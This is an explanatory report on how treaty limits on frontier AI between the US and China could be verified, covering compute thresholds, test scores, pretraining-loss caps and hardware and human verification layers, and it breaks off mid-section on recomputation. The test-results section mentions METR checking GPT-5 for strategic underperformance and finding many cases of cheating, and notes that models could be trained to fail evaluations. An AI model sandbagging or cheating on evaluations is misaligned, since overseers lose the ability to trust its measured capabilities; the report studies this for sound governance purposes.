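# Verifying Treaty Limits on Advanced AI: What Monitoring Could Show About Compliance and Intent

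## What a treaty limiting AI would ask of states, and what checking it involves

A treaty limiting advanced artificial intelligence would commit states to restrict, or at least disclose, the development of the most capable AI systems. No such treaty is in force, but researchers have written drafts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a group of states in limiting the size of training runs and restricting AI research they consider dangerous. Verification is central to their plan because the parties would not trust each other. Verification means judging from evidence whether a state is keeping a specific commitment.

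Most of the vocabulary comes from nuclear arms control, but the use of a data centre is harder to determine than that of a missile silo, which has only one. A data centre full of AI chips may answer chatbot queries one week and train a new model the next, while looking the same from the outside.

### How developers build and run frontier AI

"Frontier" AI means the most capable models at a given time. A model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the system turns an input into an output. The weights start out random. During training, software gives the model a stretch of text, the model predicts the next fragment, and the software adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers repeat this over trillions of fragments. They then train the model on tasks such as repairing a computer program, and the software adjusts the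 weights to make whatever led to success more likely.

A training run produces a model file, which anyone who holds it can copy. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control history implies for AI, Daley (2026) argues that if a regime detects a forbidden run only after the model exists and copies have spread, it provides information but no warning.

Running a finished model is called inference. Producing one answer takes far less computing than a training run, but the total across hundreds of millions of users is large. Models that reason at length before they answer use more, and Daley points out that this extra computing can add new capabilities without another training run. Training and inference can use the same chips, so the presence of a building full of chips doesn't show which one they are used for.

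The usual measure of this work is compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. The arithmetic inside a model is mostly multiplication and addition, and each such step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. Ordinary processors are far too slow, so developers buy specialised chips that perform many thousands of these operations at once. One of the best known, the Nvidia H100, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. Because companies and countries own a mixture of chips, analysts convert their holdings into H100-equivalents, counting a chip with twice the capacity of an H100 as two. The conversion is rough because two chips can rank differently depending on the number format, the memory and the connections between chips.

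A training run of 10^26 FLOP, a round number chosen for illustration, would take a developer 100 days with about 29,000 H100s. This assumes that each chip achieves 40 per cent of its peak, or 4 × 10^14 operations per second, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At that rate, the run needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, and perhaps double that with the rest of the server, the network and the cooling included, so the site would need around 40 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 30,000 American homes.

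The chips also have to exchange partial results constantly, so developers usually pack them into purpose-built halls with very fast internal networks. Daley therefore calls a large frontier run "a reasonably visible industrial event". He adds that a state might spread a run across several firms or countries, and monitors would then have to add up the parts rather than spot a single site.

### From a sensor reading to a response

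People often use "verifying" an AI treaty to mean one of four activities, which an example can help distinguish. Suppose a state declares that a data centre holds 20,000 H100-equivalents and is used only for inference. Satellite thermal images then suggest that the site gives off about twice the heat those chips could produce.

Taking the images is monitoring, which means collecting information about what a state does, with or without its cooperation. Monitoring doesn't require a treaty. Verification begins when analysts use the images to assess whthe state is keeping a commitment. They might conclude that the building probably holds more chips than the state declared, without knowing whether those chips are training anything.

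A government must then decide whether to treat the state as compliant. That judgement is political because the government has to choose how much remaining doubt to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this choice in 1963, when they argued over whether a nuclear test ban should allow seven or three inspections a year. Enforcement is whatever the government does after it decides, and Daley's examples are tighter inspection and the suspension of reciprocal market access.

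Confusing these activities makes it unclear what people mean when they call an AI treaty unverifiable. They may mean that sensors would miss a hidden run, or that sensors would detect it and no government would act. Better sensors would help only with the first problem.

Verification has two targets, correctness and completeness, which come from nuclear safeguards. Correctness means that declared chips are used as the state says they are, and completeness means that the state has left no significant computing undeclared. The difference became clear in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in a country whose declared nuclear material they had been checking for years. The equivalent for AI would be a state that keeps flawless logs at ten declared data centres but does not declare an eleventh.

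Two more terms come from cryptography. The prover is the state whose activity is being examined, and the verifier is the state or body that examines it. In a treaty between two rivals, each state is both prover and verifier, which tends to moderate what either demands. An American negotiator who wants Chinese chip logs, for example, has to consider that Chinese officials would read American ones.

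A verifier can also use its own remote monitoring, such as satellites and signals collection, which needs no access to the other side's sites. In arms control, this is called national technical means. The United States and the Soviet Union used the phrase in their 1972 agreements and promised not to interfere with each other's systems. For AI, satellites can detect large buildings, substations and cooling equipment, but not what the chips inside are computing. National technical means therefore help more with completeness than with correctness, and checking correctness will usually require some cooperation from the prover.

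### A reference case

Daley sets out a specific AI treaty, which is a useful reference point because arguments about such treaties quickly go wrong when each speaker has a different one in mind. The United States and China would have to declare in advance every AI training run that uses more than a set amount of compute on the chips the agreement covers. Any run above that threshold would be forbidden unless it was declared and monitored.

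This is a disclosure rule, so either state could train as large a model as it liked, provided it gave notice and accepted the monitoring. The agreement provides warning, which Daley concedes is weaker than a cap on capability. Compute serves as an indicator that something important is under way, and the threshold can be set high or low.

Each country's law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to generate tamper-evident records, which show whether anyone has altered them. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive narrowly defined records or reports of chip use. Its staff would compare these with chip inventories and other monitoring data. If the evidence pointed to a breach, they could request managed access, which is a visit under agreed restrictions. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant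 breach and what the consequences would be.

Timing is the hard part, because the illustrative run above takes 100 days. A secretariat that received chip records once a quarter might open the first batch when the run was nearly over. Daley therefore wants the secretariat to receive evidence during training and to have a rapid procedure for challenging a suspicious site.

The case is deliberately simplified. Other countries host relevant chips and rent out cloud computing, and a working regime would need their cooperation too.

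Daley also sets a condition on which the rest of his argument depends: both governments must value warning more than concealment. Verification, he writes, "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". He thinks the condition plausible if both governments expect development to continue and neither believes that a small, temporary lead would become a lasting monopoly. A surprised state would have to mount an expensive emergency effort to catch up. If each side fears that cost more than it values the chance to surprise the other, the exchange makes sense for both. If a large enough lead would be decisive and permanent, the exchange makes sense only for the state that is behind, because the state in front would be giving away part of its advantage. Daley assumes that the condition holds and does not try to prove it.

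### Where US-China diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China have discussed AI risk repeatedly in 2026, but neither has announced a binding cap on training compute or capability. They had one modest precedent, a November 2024 agreement on AI in nuclear command and control. A Sandia National Laboratories paper, *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), suggested using that agreement as the basis for a wider military dialogue.

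At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch talks on AI between their governments, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Beijing presented the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no parallel statement, a contrast that Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* treats as significant. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first session took place in September as part of the regular trade consultations.

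On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a system for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reported that he did not explain how it would work. Within a week, around Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments had endorsed a channel for such incidents in nearly identical sentences, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI", and it promises the next exchange "by" November rather than "in" November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later,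 EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that it was not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview, he described a much narrower agreement that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

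In the Chinese account of the same meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, but military decisions are not mentioned. Official summaries of summits are selective, so the omission does not show that Xi disagreed, but it leaves one side's description as the only public record of an oral understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

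Very little of this can be verified. An outsider can confirm that a dialogue took place, but attending a meeting doesn't limit anyone's AI programme. The incident channel would be easier to check. Each government could test whether the other answers the line, which matters because, as Lim and Kok recall, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It is much harder to establish that a government failed to send a warning. Until the parties define a reportable incident, silence from the other side could mean that nothing happened, that something happened below an unstated threshold for reporting, or that somebody chose to hide it. Named contacts, a system for classifying incidents and emergency procedures would give each side something to check, and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and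 Kok that they would also help to clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis.

The understanding on military decisions is the hardest to check. It concerns what happens inside a chain of command, perhaps in seconds, and a system that waits for a human's approval can look exactly the same from outside as one that does not. Training runs are easier to check because they need buildings and power.

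The public signs on Daley's condition are mixed. Both governments wanted an incident line, which is a modest way to warn each other. But ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent described the US lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. These statements suggest that Washington expects its lead to matter. Washington is also tightening its restrictions on the AI chips China may buy or rent. Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in making its own. A declared chip inventory would help to test that claim, and Beijing might therefore prefer not to supply one.

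On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development deliberately. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, amodo reads the letter as a request for verification technology, which would let the US and China slow down without relying on each other's word. That reading seems right, because the signatories were asking for the means to keep an agreement, which governments can develop before they agree on any limit. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) similarly examine how broad governance goals could become "concrete, checkable claims" and caution that the mechanisms for checking them vary in maturity.

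If the reference case were in force, a government might find evidence that a company in the other country had trained a very large model that nobody had declared. It would first need to establish how much compute the run used, on which chips, and when. It would then need to determine whether the run broke a rule, since the chips might fall outside the agreement, or the company might have carried out two smaller runs that the treaty does not count as one. Finally, it would need to assess intent. The company may have miscounted, deceived its own government, or followed that government's orders. Even proof of an order would not show whether the officials who gave it wanted one quick advantage or were preparing to abandon the treaty. Power readings and chip logs can help a great deal in establishing what was done, but much less in establishing intent.

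## What an AI capability limit is and how it can be measured

The reference case sets its threshold in compute, although governments worry about what a finished model could do. A capability limit in the strict sense would prohibit systems with particular abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended network unaided or doing the work of AI researchers. The published drafts mostly limit something easier to count, on the assumption that capability rises and falls with it.

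### Turning a promise into a checkable claim

A checkable claim specifies a quantity or a list and the machines or people it covers, and it implies what evidence would show it to be false. A promise "not to build dangerous AI" does not specify anything an inspector could look for.

Limits on inputs are the easiest to state as checkable claims. They cap the resources used to develop AI, so a state might claim that no training run on covered chips used more than 10^24 FLOP. Limits on use concern models that already exist. A state could claim that the chips in a certain building run only approved models, and an inspector could compare the files on the machines with the approved ones. Limits on conduct cover what people do, including research. The claim that nobody at a laboratory worked on a listed training method is checkable in principle, but most of the evidence would come from interviews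 and informants.

A treaty that limits capability itself might require that no model in the country score above 60 per cent on a given test, even after skilled testers have spent a month trying to raise its score. The month of effort matters because the same model can score very differently depending on the tools and time it has.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) aims to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. But its rules mostly govern inputs and conduct. States would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Any concentration of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. People could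 keep using existing models.

States would also restrict research into better training methods, because a cap on compute alone would still let developers train more capable models with the same compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, few enough for interviews and whistleblower programmes to be useful. Inspectors would also check that developers of medium-sized models used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

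### Training compute and the proposed thresholds

The developer reports how much compute it used for training, based on its own logs or on records that the chips generate, and the verifier needs technical checks to confirm that this data has not been falsified.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four set numerical thresholds. The four are the MIRI draft, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

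| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Limit on computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | More than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second, ban above 10^20 |

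The bans' compute limits differ by a factor of a thousand. On the same assumptions as the 10^26 FLOP example earlier, about 290 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in 100 days, while a 10^27 FLOP run would take about 290,000. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Some existing models exceed their limit. They cite estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both of which anyone can download.

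That creates a loophole, since a state could take a downloaded model and train it further without starting a large new run. The MIRI draft therefore separately bans additional training above 10^23 FLOP. Miotti and colleagues would instead require a licence for any modification that increases a model's capability, however much compute it uses. Their rule is closer to what a government cares about, but somebody would have to decide whether each modification had increased capability.

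### Why a fixed threshold decays

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, which they call algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need 10^25 / 3^t FLOP after t years. After two years, it would need about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, just above the threshold of the MIRI ban. About five weeks later, it would need less than the threshold, and a state could legally train the model if it had approval for the run.

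The number of chips needed for a given model falls too. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that a model needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024. Hardware also delivers roughly 1.3 times as many operations per dollar each year, so the cost falls even faster than the number of chips.

The rate of three is uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, a capability that initially required 10^25 FLOP would need less than 3 × 10^21 FLOP after two years, which is below even the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used test scores to estimate how fast capability rises when the training budget stays the same. The estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its scale, with a median of about 0.4.

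A treaty might also slow this decay. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured gain may come from training runs growing larger rather than from a steady flow of inventions, because some methods save far more compute in large runs than in small ones. If so, a state confined to small runs would get less than a threefold improvement each year. A single invention could still upset the schedule. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

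Treaty parties could respond by lowering the threshold every year, but they would then have to find much smaller hidden sites. They would also have to agree on how far to lower it, and published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of twenty.

Training thresholds also don't count the compute a model uses to answer questions, a weakness that would remain even if algorithmic progress stopped. Reasoning models generally do better when they can work on a problem for longer. On AIME, an American school mathematics competition, a hundredfold increase in the compute used for each answer has typically raised a model's score from about 20 to about 80 per cent. The weights stay the same, so the training compute doesn't change. An inspector who correctly established that a model took 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train would still not know how well it performs when given a lot of compute for reasoning.

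*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) raised this problem when several governments were about to write or revise laws that assumed larger training runs were the main route to greater capability. The shift Caputo described has turned out to be large. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by improvement two to three times as fast as that of other models. Part of the gain comes from extra training, which a training threshold can count, and part comes from compute used when the model is run, which the threshold leaves out.

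### Computing capacity

A limit on computing capacity restricts how much computation a group of chips could perform per second, regardless of how the chips are being used. The evidence comes from manufacturers' sales records and owners' inventories, which inspectors can check by counting chips. The verifier therefore relies less on the developer's account of its own work. Capacity limits also constrain inference, because long reasoning for many users requires chips too.

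The obvious way to exceed the intended capability while staying within a capacity limit is to run the permitted chips for longer. At 40 per cent of peak, 16 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second. They would pass the MIRI draft's 10^22 FLOP monitoring threshold in 18 days, in a room that the draft does not require anyone to monitor. They would take almost five years to reach the 10^24 FLOP ban, so the registration threshold provides some protection against a single small cluster. A hundred such clusters working together could reach that total in 18 days if exchanging results caused no delay. In practice the delay would be considerable, but Koopmanschap and Barten list training over slow connections among the trends that make thresholds harder to maintain. Their analysis also excludes consumer graphics chips, which a state could try to use.

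A limit on computing capacity can also restrict training, because a smaller cluster takes longer to complete a run. Miotti and colleagues would ban capacity above 10^19 FLOP per second, equal to about 10,000 H100s at peak. Even at peak, a cluster of that size would need more than three years to reach their training limit of 10^27 FLOP, so the capacity cap is the main constraint on a single cluster. Aguirre's capacity cap is ten times higher and would allow the same run in about 116 days.

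### Test results

Tests come closest to measuring capability itself. Evaluators give a model tasks with clear conditions for success, such as finding a flaw in a program, and record how often it succeeds. Analysts can combine many such tests into one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the scale that appears most often in arguments about limits.

A high score is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the testers may have used poor instructions or given the model too little time. Under a treaty, the prover would want a low score and could get one by submitting a weakened copy or an early version, or by training the model to fail on the kind of task it expects in the test.

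The model might also underperform without any instruction from its developer. The evaluation organisation METR looked for this when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's written reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not holding back strategically, and also found many cases of cheating. METR's confidence rested partly on OpenAI's answers to questions about how it had built and tested the model. Relying on such answers is reasonable with a cooperating company, but an inspector would have less reason to rely on answers from a rival government.

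Even a cooperative prover may keep the most useful evidence private. In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. If a treaty body published findings on the same terms, one rival would have to trust the body's judgement of the other.

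Tests also come late for a treaty meant to provide warning. Developers can test partly trained models, but a test can confirm that a model exceeds the limit only once that model exists and could be stolen or copied.

### Pretraining loss and perplexity

The fourth yardstick is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text at the end of pretraining. Pretraining is the stage in which the model learns to predict text, before developers train it on tasks, mainly through reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss became prominent as a yardstick in November 2026, when OpenAI proposed it as a basis for limits.

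To calculate a model's loss, an evaluator runs the model on text it has not seen and records the probability it gave to each fragment that came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so loss and log-perplexity are the same number. In this example the perplexity is 2, which means the model is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

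Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the simple skill of predicting text underlies most of what models can do. A model can more easily predict the next line of a program if it has worked out what the program is for. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, also published the company's own log-perplexity figures and conceded that they give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

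METR then examined how fast log-perplexity was falling, using OpenAI's results for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then roughly seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

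The cause of the change is disputed. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied a backlog of research all at once. If so, the steep part of the curve is one company catching up and may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape could be an artefact of the measurement. Either could be right. In both cases, a treaty committee that had set a limit in 2025 by extending the existing trend would have expected it to last for years, but OpenAI would have reached it within months.

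#### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on similar limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. These proposals concern companies, but perplexity limits would also interest treaty designers because they address part of the decay problem. If a better algorithm achieves the same loss with a ninth of the compute, a perplexity limit still applies to the resulting model, even if its training falls below a compute threshold. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity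 As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) preferred perplexity to compute alone for this reason, but doubted that it was exactly the right metric.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it, and he stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

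Pretraining loss can miss large differences in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *Don't Worry About the Vase* observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although a change in how the models divide text into fragments may affect the comparison. OpenAI says that letting a model reason before answering does not lower its perplexity, a measure based on loss.

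Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much models improve without a change in perplexity. He fitted a line predicting ECI score from perplexity and release date for 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so about half of the progress would have continued under a perplexity cap, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading closed models. A real cap would also lead developers to put more effort into whatever remained legal. Lorica reports that Anthropic expects companies to push reinforcement learning harder in response, even though that method has its own alignment problems.

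Developers could also game a perplexity cap by making a model look worse at prediction than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to every Z in the test text, so its perplexity is infinite, though it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick at once. Subtler tricks might involve the choice of training data or a change in what the model learns to predict, and an auditor might be unable to tell whether these were evasion or ordinary engineering.

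Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party adjudicates, because they expect auditors to catch the worst abuses and improve the standard over time. They also think a shared test set would be fairly easy to make. But their auditors would read the developer's pretraining code and inspect its data. That access would be commercially difficult to negotiate between American companies, and a treaty between the United States and China would require each state to show its rival's inspectors the methods it most wants to protect. The gaming objection therefore seems more serious for a treaty than for an industry standard.

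They also warn that developers would keep discovering better algorithms while the cap was in force. A company that abandoned the limit could then use all of those algorithms at once, and so could anyone who had stolen them. Under a treaty, the accumulated algorithms would shorten breakout, the time between when a state decides to abandon the limit and when it acquires the capability.

### Compliance without restraint, violation without danger

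Suppose that two states ban training above 10^24 FLOP because they want no model more capable than DeepSeek-R1. Restrictions on research do not fully hold, and training efficiency keeps tripling every year. Two years later, the first state declares a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, obtains approval and passes every inspection. Training an equally capable model with the methods available when the treaty was signed would have taken about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. The state has therefore complied with the treaty while exceeding the level of capability it was meant to prevent. It can raise the model's capability further after training by giving it more compute for each answer.

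In the second state, a company uses outdated methods and poor data to train a chatbot with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and declares nothing. The company has used twice the permitted compute, but the chatbot is worse than models anyone can download for free, so the country has gained no new capability. An inspector with perfect records of both training runs would clear the first state and report the second.

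## Checking the computing that a state declares

A verifier will always have imperfect records of a rival's training runs. The operator of a declared data centre may be willing to show that it kept the rules but will want to protect its model weights, its training data and what its customers typed. The verifier must therefore test the operator's account without reading most of the evidence behind it.

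*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four questions: whether the declared computation happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the same chips did anything else, and whether the state has chips it has not declared. The first three concern sites whose locations the verifier already knows, while hidden sites require separate methods. A regime is about as strong as its weakest check, because a state that wants to cheat has to defeat only one of the four.

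Their study covers computing on thousands of chips over several months. That includes the 10^26 FLOP run described earlier, but not a run just above 10^24 FLOP, where the MIRI draft's ban begins, because such a run needs only a few hundred chips.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own to answer all four questions. One layer relies on the AI chips, two on devices attached to the chips, and three on people.

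The chip layer uses the manufacturer's built-in security features. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and that software could make the chip sign a certificate for every job, recording which code and data produced which model. Confidential computing lets an agreed program process data that nobody else can read, so a verifier could test a model without seeing its weights. Together, these features would give the most detailed view of any layer, because with every other method verifiers have to infer from outside what the chip is doing.

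But the verifier has to trust the chip, and it has little reason to trust current ones. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such features. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after selling the chip, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Under a treaty between the United States and China, China would also have to trust features that an American company designed.

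Network taps avoid some of this because they don't require changes to the chip. A tap copies the data that passes between servers or chips, and analysts compare the copy with the job that the operator declared. A tap that captured everything passing between individual chips would be the most informative, but manufacturers would have to redesign the networking hardware next to each chip. Taps farther from the chips are easier to install but capture less.

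Analogue sensors measure physical quantities such as power draw and temperature. A verifier can use these readings to estimate how much computing the chips did, then subtract the operator's declared work. A large remainder suggests that the chips were also running undeclared work. Because sensors can't identify the job, the proposal pairs them with partial re-execution, in which trusted computers rerun random pieces of the declared work and check that the results match.

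The margin of error limits what sensors can establish. If the estimate for a site with 100,000 H100s could be off by 10 per cent, capacity equal to 10,000 H100s might go unexplained. On the same assumptions as before, that many chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in about three days.

The three layers that rely on people are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Frontier models take large teams. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. In the programme that Baker and colleagues outline, employees could confidentially read some of their employer's declarations and would regularly meet the verifier's staff in person. An engineer who saw that a declared job was not the one the team worked on could then tell the verifier. Interviewers would ask many employees the same narrow questions and look for conflicting accounts. Intelligence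 agencies do not need the prover's cooperation, but their evidence is hard for third parties to check.

These three need no new hardware, so governments could start on them soonest. Their reliability is hard to estimate because a state could confine a violation to a few loyal people, which becomes easier as AI does more of the engineering. They also support the technical layers, because tampering with thousands of chips or sensors takes staff, any of whom might report it.

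The study's six designs are only plausible ones, because it relies on published research and 18 expert interviews rather than trials. According to the study, a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until engineers solve a long list of problems.

### From a network tap to an agreed answer

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how taps and recomputation could work together. It is a working draft, and nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the prover is a government that colludes with all its companies to hide computing, and the verifier is a government that wants to steal the prover's secrets. The equipment has to fit existing data centres and should ideally cost less than 1 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors.

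In this design, each government uses its own computers, and no chip has to be trusted by both sides. Arms control researchers have tried for three decades to make electronics that both sides trust for nuclear inspections, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The only parts of this design that both sides must trust are simple enough to inspect, such as an optical splitter, which copies a light signal using fused glass fibres.

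The design also depends on hashes. A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, often 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, but changing even one letter produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its string or to find a second file with the same string. A hash can therefore serve as a commitment. For example, a company could give an inspector the hash of a log in March without revealing the log. If the company hands over the log in June, the inspector can hash it and compare the two strings to see whether anyone has altered the log since March.

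Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot. The question travels along an optical fibre to a group of perhaps a few hundred chips, and the answer comes back along the same link. A tap on the link copies all the traffic, including file transfers and other customers' data, and cannot separate out the bytes that belong to this question. It computes a hash for each batch of data and sends only the hashes to the verifier.

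A splitter on the outgoing line gives the prover the same signal. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap is sending nothing else. Both governments record when each hash arrives. The prover keeps the original data and writes a manifest that lists its claims about what each stretch of traffic contained.

Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. The prover feeds that data into a sealed auditing facility inside its own data centre, connected to the outside only by a few controlled lines. The facility contains at least three small computer clusters, including one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts, and one that a third party trusts. All the clusters receive the same input.

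Each cluster hashes the data and compares the result with the commitment. If the data are missing or the hashes differ, the prover has failed the challenge. The cluster then runs the declared model again on the same input and checks whether it produces the recorded answer. A different answer is harder to interpret, because the declaration may have been false or something may have malfunctioned. Finally, software checks whether the job was allowed, for example whether the model is on an approved list.

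The clusters compare their verdicts before any result leaves the facility. If the verdicts match, both governments receive an answer in a format they set in advance, which might contain only the challenged hashes and a pass. If the verdicts differ, no result leaves the facility and an investigation begins.

A government may have no AI chips that are both fast and trustworthy. Cankaya would let it use untrusted chips for the rerun, provided those chips never receive the answer the prover claimed. A rigged chip can't fake a match without access to that answer. A small trusted device holds the claimed answer and compares it with the chips' result.

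The location of the sealed facility is undecided. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee, but the prover would have to send it confidential data from every monitored site. Putting a facility in each data centre would keep the data on site but create more facilities to guard. In either case, the verifier may also have secrets to protect. A test for knowledge of biological weapons can itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a prover that saw the questions beforehand could train its model to pass.

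### Getting the same answer twice

Recomputation is convincing only if rerunning an honestly declared computation gives the same result. AI chips round numbers after each step, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Occasionally such a small difference changes the next word a model produces, and the two answers diverge from there.

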